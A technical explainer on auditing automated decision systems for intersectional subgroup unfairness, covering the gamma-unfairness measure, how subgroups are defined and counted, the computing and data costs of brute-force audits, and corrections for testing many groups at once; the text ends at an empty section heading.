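# The cost of auditing for subgroup unfairness and the choice of protected attributes

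## What a subgroup audit checks

A subgroup audit tests whether an automated decision system treats people with some combination of characteristics, such as older Black women, differently from the population as a whole. Lenders, employers, police forces and courts use such systems, and most checks on them compare groups by one characteristic at a time, such as men with women or Black applicants with white ones. A system can pass all of these checks and still treat a subgroup badly. Checking combinations takes more work because each added characteristic multiplies their number. Auditors therefore often choose only a few characteristics, and that choice determines which badly treated groups they can find.

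The audited systems are mostly classifiers. A classifier is a rule that uses the recorded facts about a person to return one of two answers, positive or negative. For a lender, positive might mean "grant the loan". The acceptance rate is the share of people who get the positive answer. If 300 of 1,000 applicants get a loan, the acceptance rate is 30%.

Other classifiers predict something that later turns out true or false, so their errors matter as well. For example, a court may use a tool that labels defendants as likely to reoffend. The tool's false positive rate is the share of defendants who do not reoffend but were labelled as likely to, out of all those who do not reoffend. If 600 of 1,000 defendants never reoffend and the tool labels 150 of them as likely to, the false positive rate is 25%. The calculation leaves out the 400 defendants who do reoffend. The arithmetic of comparing groups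 is the same whether a positive answer is welcome, as it is from the lender, or unwelcome, as it is from the court.

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, by which an audit groups people to compare how they are treated. Much of the later work on subgroup audits uses the set-up from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), in which the auditor sees each person's protected attributes and true outcome, and the classifier's decision about them. The auditor doesn't need to see the classifier's other inputs and may not know they exist. For example, a credit scoring company may have bought consumer data that it doesn't disclose. Such an audit can establish that a group fares worse, but not which input is responsible.

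### Fair on each attribute, unfair on the combination

Suppose a population is divided equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else.

| Acceptance rate | Black | White | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares men with women finds a rate of 50% for both, and so does one who compares Black people with white people. Yet the rate in each of the four groups that combine race and sex is either 0% or 100%. If half the people in each of these four groups are truly negative, the table also gives the false positive rates.

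Kearns and colleagues named this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to produce a wanted result. Cynthia Dwork and her co-authors had already pointed out in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) that parity for a group does not imply parity for its subsets. They imagined an advertiser who shows an advert at equal rates inside and outside a protected group, but picks likely buyers inside it and very unlikely ones outside, so that a click on the advert reveals that the person belongs to the group. This advertiser acts deliberately, but similar violations can also arise unintentionally, as Kearns and colleagues found when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data.

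The toy example is extreme because neither race nor sex makes any difference by itself. More often, a combination fares badly because two ordinary disadvantages add up. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a language model that rates invented personas. If the model rates a woman 3 points higher on anxiety and a Muslim 4 points higher on depression, a Muslim woman is 5 points from the reference persona in straight-line distance. That is further than either attribute alone would put her, although the two effects have only added. Many audits report a combination as a special case whenever it fares worse than each of its parts. On synthetic data with no interaction between attributes, that test still flagged 66 of 738 combinations on average. On 13 real language models, it flagged 7.1% of combinations, while a test for departures from the sum flagged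 3.0%.

In these audits, the difference matters more for explaining unfairness than for detecting it. A group that suffers two stacked disadvantages is still badly treated, and a subgroup audit should report it, but that finding is not evidence that the two identities interact. Stacked disadvantages also tend to show up in single-attribute audits, whereas a gerrymandered pattern like the one in the table does not.

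### Measuring how badly a subgroup fares

Some gap between groups turns up in any real dataset, so an auditor needs a measure and a limit. Kearns and colleagues multiply the size of the gap by the size of the group. For acceptance rates, the γ-unfairness of a subgroup (γ is the Greek letter gamma) is

share of the population in the subgroup × |overall acceptance rate − subgroup's acceptance rate|

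and a classifier passes at limit γ if no subgroup in the chosen collection exceeds γ. In the table above, each combined group is 25% of the population and sits 50 points from the overall rate, which gives 0.125.

A group that makes up 10% of the population and has a 20-point gap reaches a limit of 0.02, because 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. A group of 2% with a 100-point gap reaches the same limit, because 0.02 × 1.00 = 0.02. Among 10,000 applicants, a score of 0.02 means that the group has 200 fewer acceptances than the overall rate would give it. The first group is short by 200 acceptances among its 1,000 members, and the second is short by one for each of its 200 members.

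The second group's score cannot quite reach 0.02, because the group's own members count towards the overall rate. If a lender rejects all of them and accepts everyone else, the overall rate is 98% and the score is 0.0196. A limit of 0.02 can therefore never flag a group of 2% or less, however the classifier treats its members.

For false positive rates the formula changes in one place:

share of the population that is in the subgroup and truly negative × |overall false positive rate − subgroup's false positive rate|

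*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) shows that the false positive measure equals the acceptance-rate measure computed on only the truly negative people, multiplied by their share of the population. This affects how published values should be read. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) explains a value of 0.02 as a 20-percentage-point gap in false positive rates for a group of 10% of the population. That holds if the 10% counts only the group's truly negative members. If the group is 10% of everyone and 70% of its members are truly negative, the same gap gives a value of 0.014.

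### Why small groups count for less

The main reason for weighting by size is that a rate computed from a few people varies widely by chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) notes that in small enough groups, the uncertainty is larger than the disparity being measured. The weight keeps such groups from dominating the audit. It also lets Kearns and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the scores in a sample are close to the scores in the population for every group at once.

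In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) object that weighting by group size reduces the influence of the very people a fairness measure ought to protect. In their example, a classifier gives the positive answer to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. Its γ-unfairness for the minority is 0.063 if the minority is a tenth of the population, but about 0.007 if it is a hundredth, even though the classifier treats individuals the same way in both cases. Foulds and colleagues grant that the measure has an ethical defence as well as a statistical one, since a utilitarian could accept it on the grounds that reducing unfairness for a large group benefits more people. They propose instead comparing groups by the ratio of their rates, which is 8 to 1 here whatever the minority's size. However, Gohar and Cheng (2023) point out in *A Survey on Intersectional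 Fairness in Machine Learning* that with many combinations of attributes, some groups have too few records to estimate this ratio.

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) extend this objection in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that a standard of fairness should not be lower for some groups than for others, a requirement they call "minimal justice". Under γ-unfairness, a group one fifth the size of another can have a gap up to five times as wide before breaching the same limit. They also worry about incentives, because an organisation that gathers more records on a minority raises that group's share of the data and therefore its unfairness score. The organisation may then fail an audit it would have passed with fewer records. In the example from Foulds and colleagues, increasing the minority's share of the records from 1% to 10% would turn a pass at the 0.02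 limit into a clear failure.

The incentive problem seems avoidable. Kearns and colleagues define the share over the population, so extra records change the score only when the auditor treats the dataset as the population. But auditors do this, as Kearns and colleagues did in their own experiments. The complaint about unequal standards is harder to answer because it concerns the definition itself.

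Molina and Loiseau argue in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) that a decision maker who is told the weighted score is below some limit may not know how to interpret it. An auditor can partly address this by reporting the size of the gap and the group's share of the population separately. A 70-point gap in 1% of the population gives the same product as a 7-point gap in 10%, but the two situations are very different.

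### Certificates

An audit that finds a violation returns a certificate, which is a specific subgroup whose γ-unfairness exceeds the limit. For example, if Black women are 25% of applicants and their acceptance rate is 0%, against 50% overall, that subgroup is a certificate for any limit below 0.125. Anyone with the same data can verify the certificate with one calculation, without trusting or understanding the search that produced it.

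A clean result is weaker evidence because it covers only the subgroups in the auditor's collection, and the search may miss unfairness even among those. In the toy example, an auditor who checks only men, women, Black people and white people would declare the classifier fair, and would be right about those four groups.

### Which sets of people can be groups

Auditors mostly build their collections from one of two kinds of subgroup, which Němeček and colleagues call conjunction and linear subgroups. A conjunction subgroup fixes the values of some attributes and leaves any others open. For example, "women over 60" includes women of every race. A conjunction that fixes the value of every protected attribute is a cell, like each of the four inner boxes of the table.

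To define a linear subgroup, the auditor gives each protected attribute a weight, adds up the weights of the attributes each person has, and includes everyone whose total reaches a threshold. For example, a person might get one point each for being over 60, having a disability and being born abroad, and the group might include everyone with at least two points. No single conjunction describes that group, because any two of the three attributes are enough to qualify.

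Every conjunction can also be written as a linear subgroup. For example, "Black and female" is a linear subgroup in which each of the two attributes scores one point, nothing else scores, and the threshold is two. Linear subgroups therefore cover more, and they can use quantities such as income without dividing them into bands. However, Němeček and colleagues prefer conjunctions for detecting bias because a linear subgroup may combine parts of several groups, which makes it harder to say who is being treated badly and what to do about it.

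Neither family contains every set of people. In the toy example, the set with the highest score is "Black men and white women", which scores 0.25 (half the population times a 50-point gap). No conjunction or choice of weights picks out this set. The audit still succeeds because each of the four cells is a conjunction, and any one of them can serve as a certificate.

If an audit allowed every conceivable set of people to count as a group, it would find any classifier that makes mistakes unfair to the people it got wrong. For example, the defendants whom the court's tool wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend would form a group with a false positive rate of 100%. Because an auditor could construct such a group for every imperfect classifier, finding one is not evidence of discrimination.

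Kearns and colleagues rule this out with two restrictions. First, group membership must depend only on protected attributes, so the auditor cannot use the classifier's decisions to pick the members. Second, the rules that define groups must come from a class of limited flexibility, because a sufficiently intricate rule over the attributes could still single out the misclassified people one by one. Specifically, the class must have a bounded VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of records that the rules in the class can divide in every possible way. With that bound and enough data, a gap in the sample reflects a similar gap in the population.

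Conjunctions and linear subgroups over a fixed list of attributes meet the condition, but each added attribute loosens it. With enough finely recorded attributes, a conjunction can match only one person, whose recorded acceptance rate is either 0% or 100%.

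## How many subgroups a brute-force audit has to check

A brute-force audit computes the γ-unfairness of every subgroup on a list and reports the worst. Kearns and colleagues point out that each group takes one estimate, so the work grows in proportion to the number of groups. An auditor who knows the length of the list can therefore work out in advance how long the audit will take and whether that is practical.

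Merging protected attributes into one does not reduce the number of subgroups to check. An auditor could combine race, sex and age into a single attribute, with values such as "white woman over 60", and run an ordinary single-attribute audit on it. But the number of merged values grows exponentially with the number of attributes, as Němeček and colleagues note.

### Cells and conjunctions

Suppose every protected attribute has two values, yes and no. Each added attribute splits every cell in two, so d attributes give 2ᵈ cells. A conjunction subgroup can set each attribute to yes, set it to no, or leave it open, so there are 3ᵈ conjunction subgroups. Race and sex in the toy example give nine subgroups: the four cells, men, women, Black people, white people, and the whole population, which leaves both attributes open.

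In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) write each conjunction as a string in which X marks an attribute that can take any value. With four yes/no attributes, X1X0 stands for everyone with a yes on the second and a no on the fourth. Each position can be 0, 1 or X, so there are 3⁴ = 81 such strings.

Adding an attribute with k values multiplies the number of cells by k and the number of conjunctions by k + 1, since "open" acts as one more value. *Data Cube* (Gray et al., 1997) applies the same rule to a database table of car sales with two models, three years and three colours. The table has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 cells, and 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 entries once it includes every subtotal.

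The table below gives the counts for yes/no attributes. The last column assumes a speed of a million conjunctions a second, which a fast program on an ordinary computer can reach with a couple of thousand records.

| Yes/no attributes | Single-attribute groups | Cells | Conjunction subgroups | Time for all conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 | under a second |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 243 | under a second |
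| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 59,049 | under a second |
| 18 | 36 | 262,144 | 387,420,489 | 6.5 minutes |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 3,486,784,401 | 58 minutes |

Checking only the cells would take much less computation, and for some measures it is enough. Foulds and colleagues prove that if their ratio measure stays within a limit for every cell, it stays within that limit for every larger group too. This doesn't hold for γ-unfairness, which weights each group by its size, so an auditor who uses it has to check the larger groups as well. With ten attributes and equally common combinations, each cell holds less than 0.1% of the population, so no cell can reach a limit of 0.02. Yet if a lender accepts 70% of men and 30% of women, women as a whole score 0.10.

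### Why published counts differ

Papers often give different numbers of subgroups for the same attributes, mostly because they count different kinds of groups. Many count only cells, which combine one value of every attribute, so each person belongs to exactly one cell. *MESD* (2026), which measures whether explanations of a model's decisions are equally stable across groups, uses cells. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) also does, counting 2^q subgroups for q attributes and treating single-attribute groups as an addition.

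Kearns and colleagues also give 2ᵈ, but for conjunctions. Their example is a Facebook hate speech policy, reported in 2017, that protected any group defined by a combination of eight attributes, including race, sex and religious affiliation. 2ᵈ is right if groups can be defined by only one value of each attribute. With race and sex, the list might then be "Black", "female", "Black and female" and everyone, which leaves out white women. Allowing two values for each of Facebook's eight attributes raises the count from 256 to 6,561.

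Foulds and colleagues count the groups that fix one attribute, then those that fix two, and so on. For d attributes with k values each, the total is (k + 1)ᵈ − 1. This includes every conjunction except the whole population, which an audit can skip because it cannot differ from its own average.

*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) gives a maximum of 3ᵈ subgroups for d yes/no attributes, but its totals for real datasets follow a different rule. One dataset, on the incomes of Californians, has ten age bands, six regions of birth, two sexes and nine races, which makes 10 × 6 × 2 × 9 = 1,080 cells and 11 × 7 × 3 × 10 = 2,310 conjunctions. The paper reports 1,229 subgroups, which equals the 2,310 conjunctions minus the 1,080 cells and the whole population, although its definition of a subgroup includes cells.

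*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives a rough figure of "over one thousand categories" for six religions, seven races, 20 countries of origin and three sexual orientations. The exact number is 2,520 cells, or 4,704 conjunctions if any attribute can be left unspecified.

Whether an audit checks cells or conjunctions affects the number of subgroups most when there are many attributes with few values each. The Californian data have about two conjunctions per cell, whereas 18 yes/no attributes produce almost 1,500 conjunctions per cell.

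### Finer categories

Recording an attribute in more detail adds conjunctions even when the number of attributes stays the same. If the Californian data split age into two bands instead of ten, there would be 3 × 7 × 3 × 10 = 630 conjunctions instead of 2,310. The census files behind the dataset record 221 places of birth, which Němeček and colleagues combined into six groups by continent. Keeping all 221 would give 73,260 conjunctions.

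A conjunction can specify only one age band, so with ten bands it cannot express "over 60" if that covers several of them. If an auditor adds such ranges, age multiplies the number of subgroups by 55 instead of 11, because ten ordered bands form 55 unbroken ranges, counting single bands and the full span. Allowing any combination of bands, such as people in their twenties or their seventies, raises the factor to 1,023.

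Data formats can also inflate the count. Machine learning software often stores a ten-band attribute as ten yes/no columns, one for each band. Applying the 3ᵈ rule to those columns gives 59,049 rules for age alone. Most of them are contradictory, such as "in their twenties and in their forties", or describe the same group as another rule. Only 1,023 distinct groups could have any members. An auditor who estimates the work from the number of columns may therefore give up on a feasible audit.

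### From counts to running time

The simplest program checks every record for membership in each group, so the number of checks is the number of groups times the number of records. In one experiment, Kearns and colleagues used data on 1,994 US communities with 18 protected attributes, some of them continuous, such as the percentage of white residents. For comparisons on a single attribute, they split the communities at the attribute's average. Splitting all 18 attributes that way would give 3¹⁸ conjunctions, and checking each against 1,994 records would take about 8 × 10¹¹ elementary steps. At a million groups a second, the audit would take six and a half minutes, as shown in the table. A program a thousand times slower would need four and a half days, which is slow but feasible.

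A program can avoid most of this work by reading each record once and updating the tallies of all the groups that contain it. Each record belongs to 2ᵈ conjunctions, because for each attribute, a conjunction can either specify the record's value or leave that attribute unspecified. For the 1,994 communities, this takes 1,994 × 2¹⁸, or about 523 million, updates, roughly 1,500 times fewer steps than checking every record against every group.

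Gray and colleagues describe this method and an alternative that is often faster. The program first fills in the cells, then adds them up to get the larger groups. For example, the total for women is the total for Black women plus the total for white women. With 18 yes/no attributes, this takes about 387 million additions for each quantity counted. After the first pass through the data, the number of records no longer affects the running time, so an audit of two million people would take hardly longer than an audit of two thousand.

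Adding up counts works for γ-unfairness because the score depends only on how many people are in the group and how many of them got a positive answer. It would not work for every statistic. Gray and colleagues point out that medians cannot be computed from a fixed-size summary of each part, so an audit comparing median loan sizes would have to go back to the records. The program also needs memory to store the totals it will add up later. Two four-byte counts per group take about 3 gigabytes for 18 attributes and 28 gigabytes for 20.

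Many of the groups on a long list have no members. For any choice of attributes to fix, each of the 1,994 records falls into exactly one of the resulting groups, so at most 1,994 of those groups can have members. Fixing 11 of the 18 attributes already produces 2,048 groups. Added up over every choice of attributes, at least 175 million of the 387 million conjunctions (45%) are empty, as are more than 99% of the cells, which fix all 18 attributes. A simpler bound comes from the fact that each record belongs to 2ᵈ groups, so n records can fill at most n × 2ᵈ of them. Here that bound is 523 million, which is more than the whole list, so it does not show that any group is empty.

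With finer categories, almost all the conjunctions are empty. If each of the 18 attributes had ten bands, there would be 11¹⁸, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁸, conjunctions, and checking them one by one at a million a second would take about 176,000 years. But the 1,994 records could still fall into at most 523 million of them. A program that goes through the records and stores only the groups they belong to would make the same 523 million updates as before. Most of those groups would contain one or two communities. Search methods that discard small groups early can reduce the work further.

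### Linear subgroups on a grid

Linear subgroups are harder to list because their weights can take any value. One solution is to limit each weight to a fixed grid of values and check every combination. Kearns and colleagues did this in an audit of two attributes. They used 20 values between −1 and 1 for each weight and fixed the threshold at zero, which gave 400 groups.

Each extra attribute multiplies the number of groups in the grid by 20, whereas an extra yes/no attribute only triples the number of conjunctions. Four attributes give 160,000 groups, and 18 give about 2.6 × 10²³. At a million groups a second, checking all the groups for 18 attributes would take about 8 billion years.

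Some of these checks are redundant. When the threshold is zero, doubling all the weights does not change who is in the group, so the weights 0.1 and 0.2 pick out the same communities as 0.2 and 0.4. If the 20 values run from −1 to 0.9, the 400 combinations contain only 240 different directions, plus the case where both weights are zero and everyone belongs. The grid can also miss groups that lie between its directions.

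### Listing every distinct linear subgroup

The alternative to a grid is to list every group that any weights could produce. There are infinitely many possible weights, but for the audit, two sets of weights define the same group if they pick out the same records. A finite dataset therefore has finitely many linear subgroups, a fact that Kearns and colleagues use in their proofs.

Thomas Cover published an exact count in 1965, which Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, restate. With a threshold of zero, the number of ways to split n records on d attributes is

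2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula requires the records to be in "general position", which means that no set of d or fewer of them is linearly dependent. For two attributes, this says that no record lies at the origin and no two lie on the same line through it.

With two attributes, each record is a point on a plane, and the boundary of a group is a straight line through the origin. As the line makes a full turn, it passes each point twice, and each time one record enters or leaves the group. So n records give 2n groups, or 3,988 for the 1,994 communities.

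For more attributes, *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains the formula by adding one record at a time. If a boundary that produces a given split of the existing records can also pass through the new record, tilting it slightly can put that record on either side, so one split becomes two. Otherwise, the new record can fall on only one side, and the split remains one. The number of splits that double equals the number of splits of the existing records with one attribute fewer, because forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one degree of freedom. Repeating this step for each record produces the sum above.

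The next table compares the grid with the full list for 1,994 records, again at a million groups a second.

| Attributes | Groups on the grid | Time | All distinct linear subgroups | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | under a second | 3,988 | under a second |
| 3 | 8,000 | under a second | 3,974,044 | 4 seconds |
| 4 | 160,000 | under a second | 2.6 billion | 44 minutes |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 3 seconds | 1.3 trillion | 15 days |
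| 10 | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 4 months | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 85 billion years |
| 18 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 8 billion years | 6.5 × 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10²⁸ years |

For two or three attributes, checking the full list takes so little computation that a grid saves little time, and the grid's gaps can affect the result. With 240 directions and records spread evenly around the origin, about 17 records change sides between one direction and the next. Each can move the score by up to 0.0005, so a group in the middle of a gap could score about 0.004 more than its nearest neighbour on the grid, which is a fifth of a 0.02 limit. From about five attributes, the full list takes a lot of computation, and a grid saves time but leaves these gaps. By 18 attributes, neither the full list nor a grid is possible.

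These figures assume a threshold of zero. Letting the threshold vary has the same effect on the count as adding an attribute, as *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) notes. Two attributes then give 3,974,044 groups instead of 3,988.

When records are not in general position, there are fewer splits. This is normal for yes/no attributes, because many people share the same values and no boundary can separate them. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that with a free threshold the formula still gives an upper limit for any set of points. Two yes/no attributes give only four distinct points, one for each cell, so the limit is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. Linear subgroups reach this limit. There are 16 ways to pick some, all or none of the four cells, and a linear subgroup can match any of them except "Black men and white women"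 and "Black women and white men". An auditor could check the 14 subgroups by hand, even if the data covered a million people.

Whether a brute-force audit is intractable therefore depends on how groups are defined as much as on the number of attributes. Kearns and colleagues explain that they kept only two of their 18 attributes to make brute force tractable. They had to drop some attributes to check linear subgroups, since checking all 18 would have taken billions of years even on the grid. If they had split each attribute into two values and limited groups to conjunctions, they could have checked all 18 in minutes.

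## How much data each subgroup needs

Most audits of conjunction subgroups run short of data before they run short of computing time. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) sampled 5,000 diabetes patients from US hospital records and grouped them by race (four categories), age (four bands) and gender (two). These attributes make 32 cells and 75 conjunctions, which a computer can check in well under a second. The sample has 2,689 women, and 620 of them are over 80, but only six of those 620 are Hispanic. Eight of the 32 cells have fewer than ten patients, and nearly half have fewer than 25.

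### How quickly cells shrink

Any rate estimated from a random sample has a margin of error. At the usual 95% confidence level, this margin is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of people sampled. For a rate near 50%, the margin is ±31 percentage points with 10 people, ±10 with 100 and ±3 with 1,000. If five out of ten applicants from a group get a loan, the group's true acceptance rate could be from about 19% to 81%.

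Each added yes/no attribute halves the average cell. The table below starts from 10,000 people and assumes that all cells are the same size.

| Yes/no attributes | Cells | People per cell | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 2 | 4 | 2,500 | ±2 points |
| 5 | 32 | 313 | ±5.5 points |
| 7 | 128 | 78 | ±11 points |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | ±31 points |
| 14 | 16,384 | 0.6 | most cells have one person or none |

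In real data, the smallest cells are much smaller than the average. Audits of error rates have even less data per group, because a false positive rate uses only the members of each group whose true label is negative.

Below a certain size, no result from a group can count as evidence of unfair treatment. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated this limit for a test at the 5% level. If a lender rejects half of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections for the test to detect a disadvantage. Chance alone would produce eight or more rejections 5.5% of the time, and nine or more 1.1% of the time. If the lender rejects 90% of all applicants, a group with no acceptances needs at least 35 members for the test to detect a disadvantage. Chance alone would produce 35 rejections in a row about 2.5% of the time, which is the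 most that a two-sided 5% test allows in each direction.

### Why size-weighted scores need less data

Kearns and colleagues nevertheless call the statistical side of checking 2ᵈ groups "not a large obstacle". This is compatible with the table because they are estimating a different quantity. The table concerns the rate within each cell, whereas γ-unfairness multiplies a group's gap by its share of the population, which makes it an average over the whole dataset.

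If the overall acceptance rate is known to be 60%, a group's γ-unfairness can be computed by assigning −0.4 to each accepted member, +0.6 to each rejected member, and 0 to everyone outside the group. The γ-unfairness is the absolute value of the average over all records. With 10,000 records, even a ten-person group's γ-unfairness is based on an average of 10,000 numbers. Nearly all of them are zeros, but the zeros are informative because they show that the group is small, and a small group must have a small γ-unfairness.

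Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far such an average can stray. For N independent records whose values span a range of 1, the probability that the sample average is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). To cover many groups, the auditor can use the union bound: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. With M groups, the probability that any score is off by more than ε is therefore at most 2M × e^(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

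ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / 2N )

The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, M. With 3ᵈ conjunctions of d attributes, ln M is about 1.1 × d, so the data needed grows roughly linearly with the number of attributes, even though the number of groups grows exponentially. Kearns and colleagues prove a similar result for linear subgroups, of which there are infinitely many. Their result uses the VC dimension instead of the logarithm, and the VC dimension also grows linearly with the number of attributes.

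The next table compares the two tasks. The third column gives the number of records needed to estimate every conjunction's γ-unfairness to within 0.02 simultaneously, with 95% confidence. The last column gives the number needed to put 96 people in every cell, which is enough for a margin of error of ±10 points for each cell separately.

| Yes/no attributes | Conjunctions | Records for all scores within 0.02 | Records for ±10 points in each cell |
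|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 7,400 | 384 |
| 5 | 243 | 11,500 | 3,100 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 18,300 | 98,000 |
| 14 | 4,782,969 | 23,800 | 1.6 million |
| 18 | 387,420,489 | 29,300 | 25 million |

Whether data or computing time is the tighter limit depends on what the auditor wants to know. Checking the conjunctions of 18 yes/no attributes takes minutes, but measuring the rate in every cell takes 25 million records. For size-weighted scores, the data requirement stays modest, and computing time becomes the tighter limit once there are too many groups to list.

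Small datasets are a problem even for these scores. Kearns and colleagues' data has 1,994 records, one per community, for which the formula gives an error of 0.077 with 18 yes/no attributes and 0.038 with two. Both figures exceed a limit such as 0.02, though actual errors are usually smaller because Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst case.

Němeček and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy, the largest difference in any conjunction subgroup's share between two populations. The populations might be a training dataset and a census, or the people a classifier accepts and those it rejects. They prove that the true discrepancy is very unlikely to exceed the one measured in samples by more than

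4 × √( (2d + ln(2/δ)) / 2N )

where d is the number of yes/no attributes and N is the size of the smaller sample. With 10,000 records from each population and δ = 0.05, this error term is 0.159 for 14 attributes and 0.078 for two. Because either sample can fail with probability δ, these values hold with 90% confidence. For 95% confidence they rise slightly, to 0.161 and 0.082. Going from two attributes to 14 multiplies the number of conjunctions by 531,441 but only doubles the error, and about 41,000 records from each population would bring it back down to 0.08. By contrast, total variation distance, which adds up the differences over all cells, needs a sample that grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

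An error of 0.16 is still large for a share of the population, because a group could make up 10% of one population and be absent from the other, and the difference would be within that error. The proof inflates the error by rounding ln 3 (about 1.1) up to 2 and including an extra factor of 2. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to each sample gives an error of 0.062 for 14 attributes and 0.034 for two.

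None of these guarantees helps someone who wants to know a small group's actual acceptance rate. The auditor has to divide γ-unfairness by the group's share of the population to recover the gap, and this magnifies the error. An error of 0.02 in the score becomes ±4 percentage points for a group that is half the population, ±20 points for a tenth, and ±200 points for a hundredth, which gives no information.

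### Replacing point estimates with tests

Under most fairness metrics, which have no such weighting, a classifier is unfair if a group's observed rate is too far from the overall rate. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that this comparison becomes meaningless when groups are sparse. In a group of one, for example, accuracy is either 0% or 100%, however good the classifier is. They estimate that a European audit could easily run into this problem, since three yes/no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities make 2,592 groups even without age.

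They propose asking whether the classifier performs well enough for every group, instead of equally well, and accounting for uncertainty in the answer. An "optimist" presumes the classifier is fair until proven unfair, adds 1.64 standard errors to each group's observed accuracy, and reports the lowest result across all groups. A "pessimist" presumes it is unfair and subtracts 1.64 standard errors instead, again reporting the lowest result. For a group of 1,000 with an observed accuracy of 70%, the two figures are 72% and 68%. For a group of ten with the same accuracy, they are 94% and 46%.

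Both versions apply the same standard to large and small groups, unlike γ-unfairness. But under the optimist's version, an organisation can benefit from collecting little data, because a badly served group with few records keeps a high upper figure. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge this risk. In their experiments on 18 benchmark datasets, both figures tended to rise when they added records from the group with the lowest result. But the researchers also retrained the models on each larger sample, so the rise may partly reflect better models.

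The standard error formula is also unreliable in the smallest groups. In one benchmark, it gave a group with a single member a pessimistic accuracy of −11%. When a classifier is right about every member of a group, the standard error is zero, so the pessimistic estimate is 100% accuracy even if the group has only one or two people. Other methods work better with small samples. Ferrara and colleagues count the accepted and rejected people inside and outside the group, and switch to a Bayesian calculation if any of the four counts is below 30. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, uses a separate method for one of its measures in groups of 50 or fewer.

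Ferrara and colleagues also show that a fixed limit on the gap can give inconsistent results for small groups and miss gaps in large ones. They trained models on 20 random splits of data from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. For one small group, a limit of 10 percentage points signalled unfairness in roughly half of the splits, while their test gave the same result in all 20. In Adult, a dataset of US incomes, the fixed limit missed a gap in a large group that was too consistent to be due to chance. Weighting by size did not help, because no single limit on the weighted score separated the statistically significant gaps from the rest.

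### False alarms when testing many groups

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm for one fair group in 20. If an auditor tests all 59,049 conjunctions of ten yes/no attributes, and every group is large enough to test, a perfectly fair classifier will produce about 2,950 false alarms.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. By the union bound, this keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%. For 59,049 tests, it makes each margin of error 2.5 times as wide, so the margin for a group of 100 goes from ±10 points to ±25. It also raises the minimum size at which a group can be flagged. If a lender rejects half of all applicants, a group whose applicants were all rejected needs at least six members to be flagged by a single test and at least 22 after the correction.

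Himmelreich and colleagues suggest this correction for independent groups and leave overlapping ones aside. The union bound also holds for overlapping groups, but it is stricter than necessary because tests on nearly identical groups are largely redundant.

Auditors who can tolerate some false alarms often use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. The auditor first calculates a p-value for each group, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. The auditor then ranks the m groups from smallest p-value to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most 5% × k/m, and flags the first k groups.

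Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, argue that the choice of correction should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying that it is treated fairly. They searched 58 combinations of race, gender and age in COMPAS data on 6,781 people for groups with a false positive rate more than 5 percentage points above average, and accepted that up to 10% of the flags might be false.

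For certification, Cherian and Candès want limits on every group's disparity that all hold at once. They resample the dataset many times, record the largest estimation error across all groups each time, and take the level that 95% of these largest errors stay below. This accounts for overlaps between groups, because the errors of overlapping groups rise and fall together in each resample. They weight the errors by group size, since the errors of tiny groups would otherwise dominate the maximum. They then rescale the limits to make them useful for groups above a chosen share of the population, such as 1%. Below that share, the limits widen rapidly.

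*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) builds on their framework with a different kind of test, but certifies a model as fair if the confidence intervals for its disparities contain zero. That is a weak standard for small groups, whose intervals are so wide that they usually contain zero. In *KAISEN* (2026), an audit procedure for models that predict clinical risk, the auditor avoids this problem by marking groups below a minimum size as too small to test and reporting the smallest disparity the audit could have detected with its data.

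### A score for statistically supported unfairness

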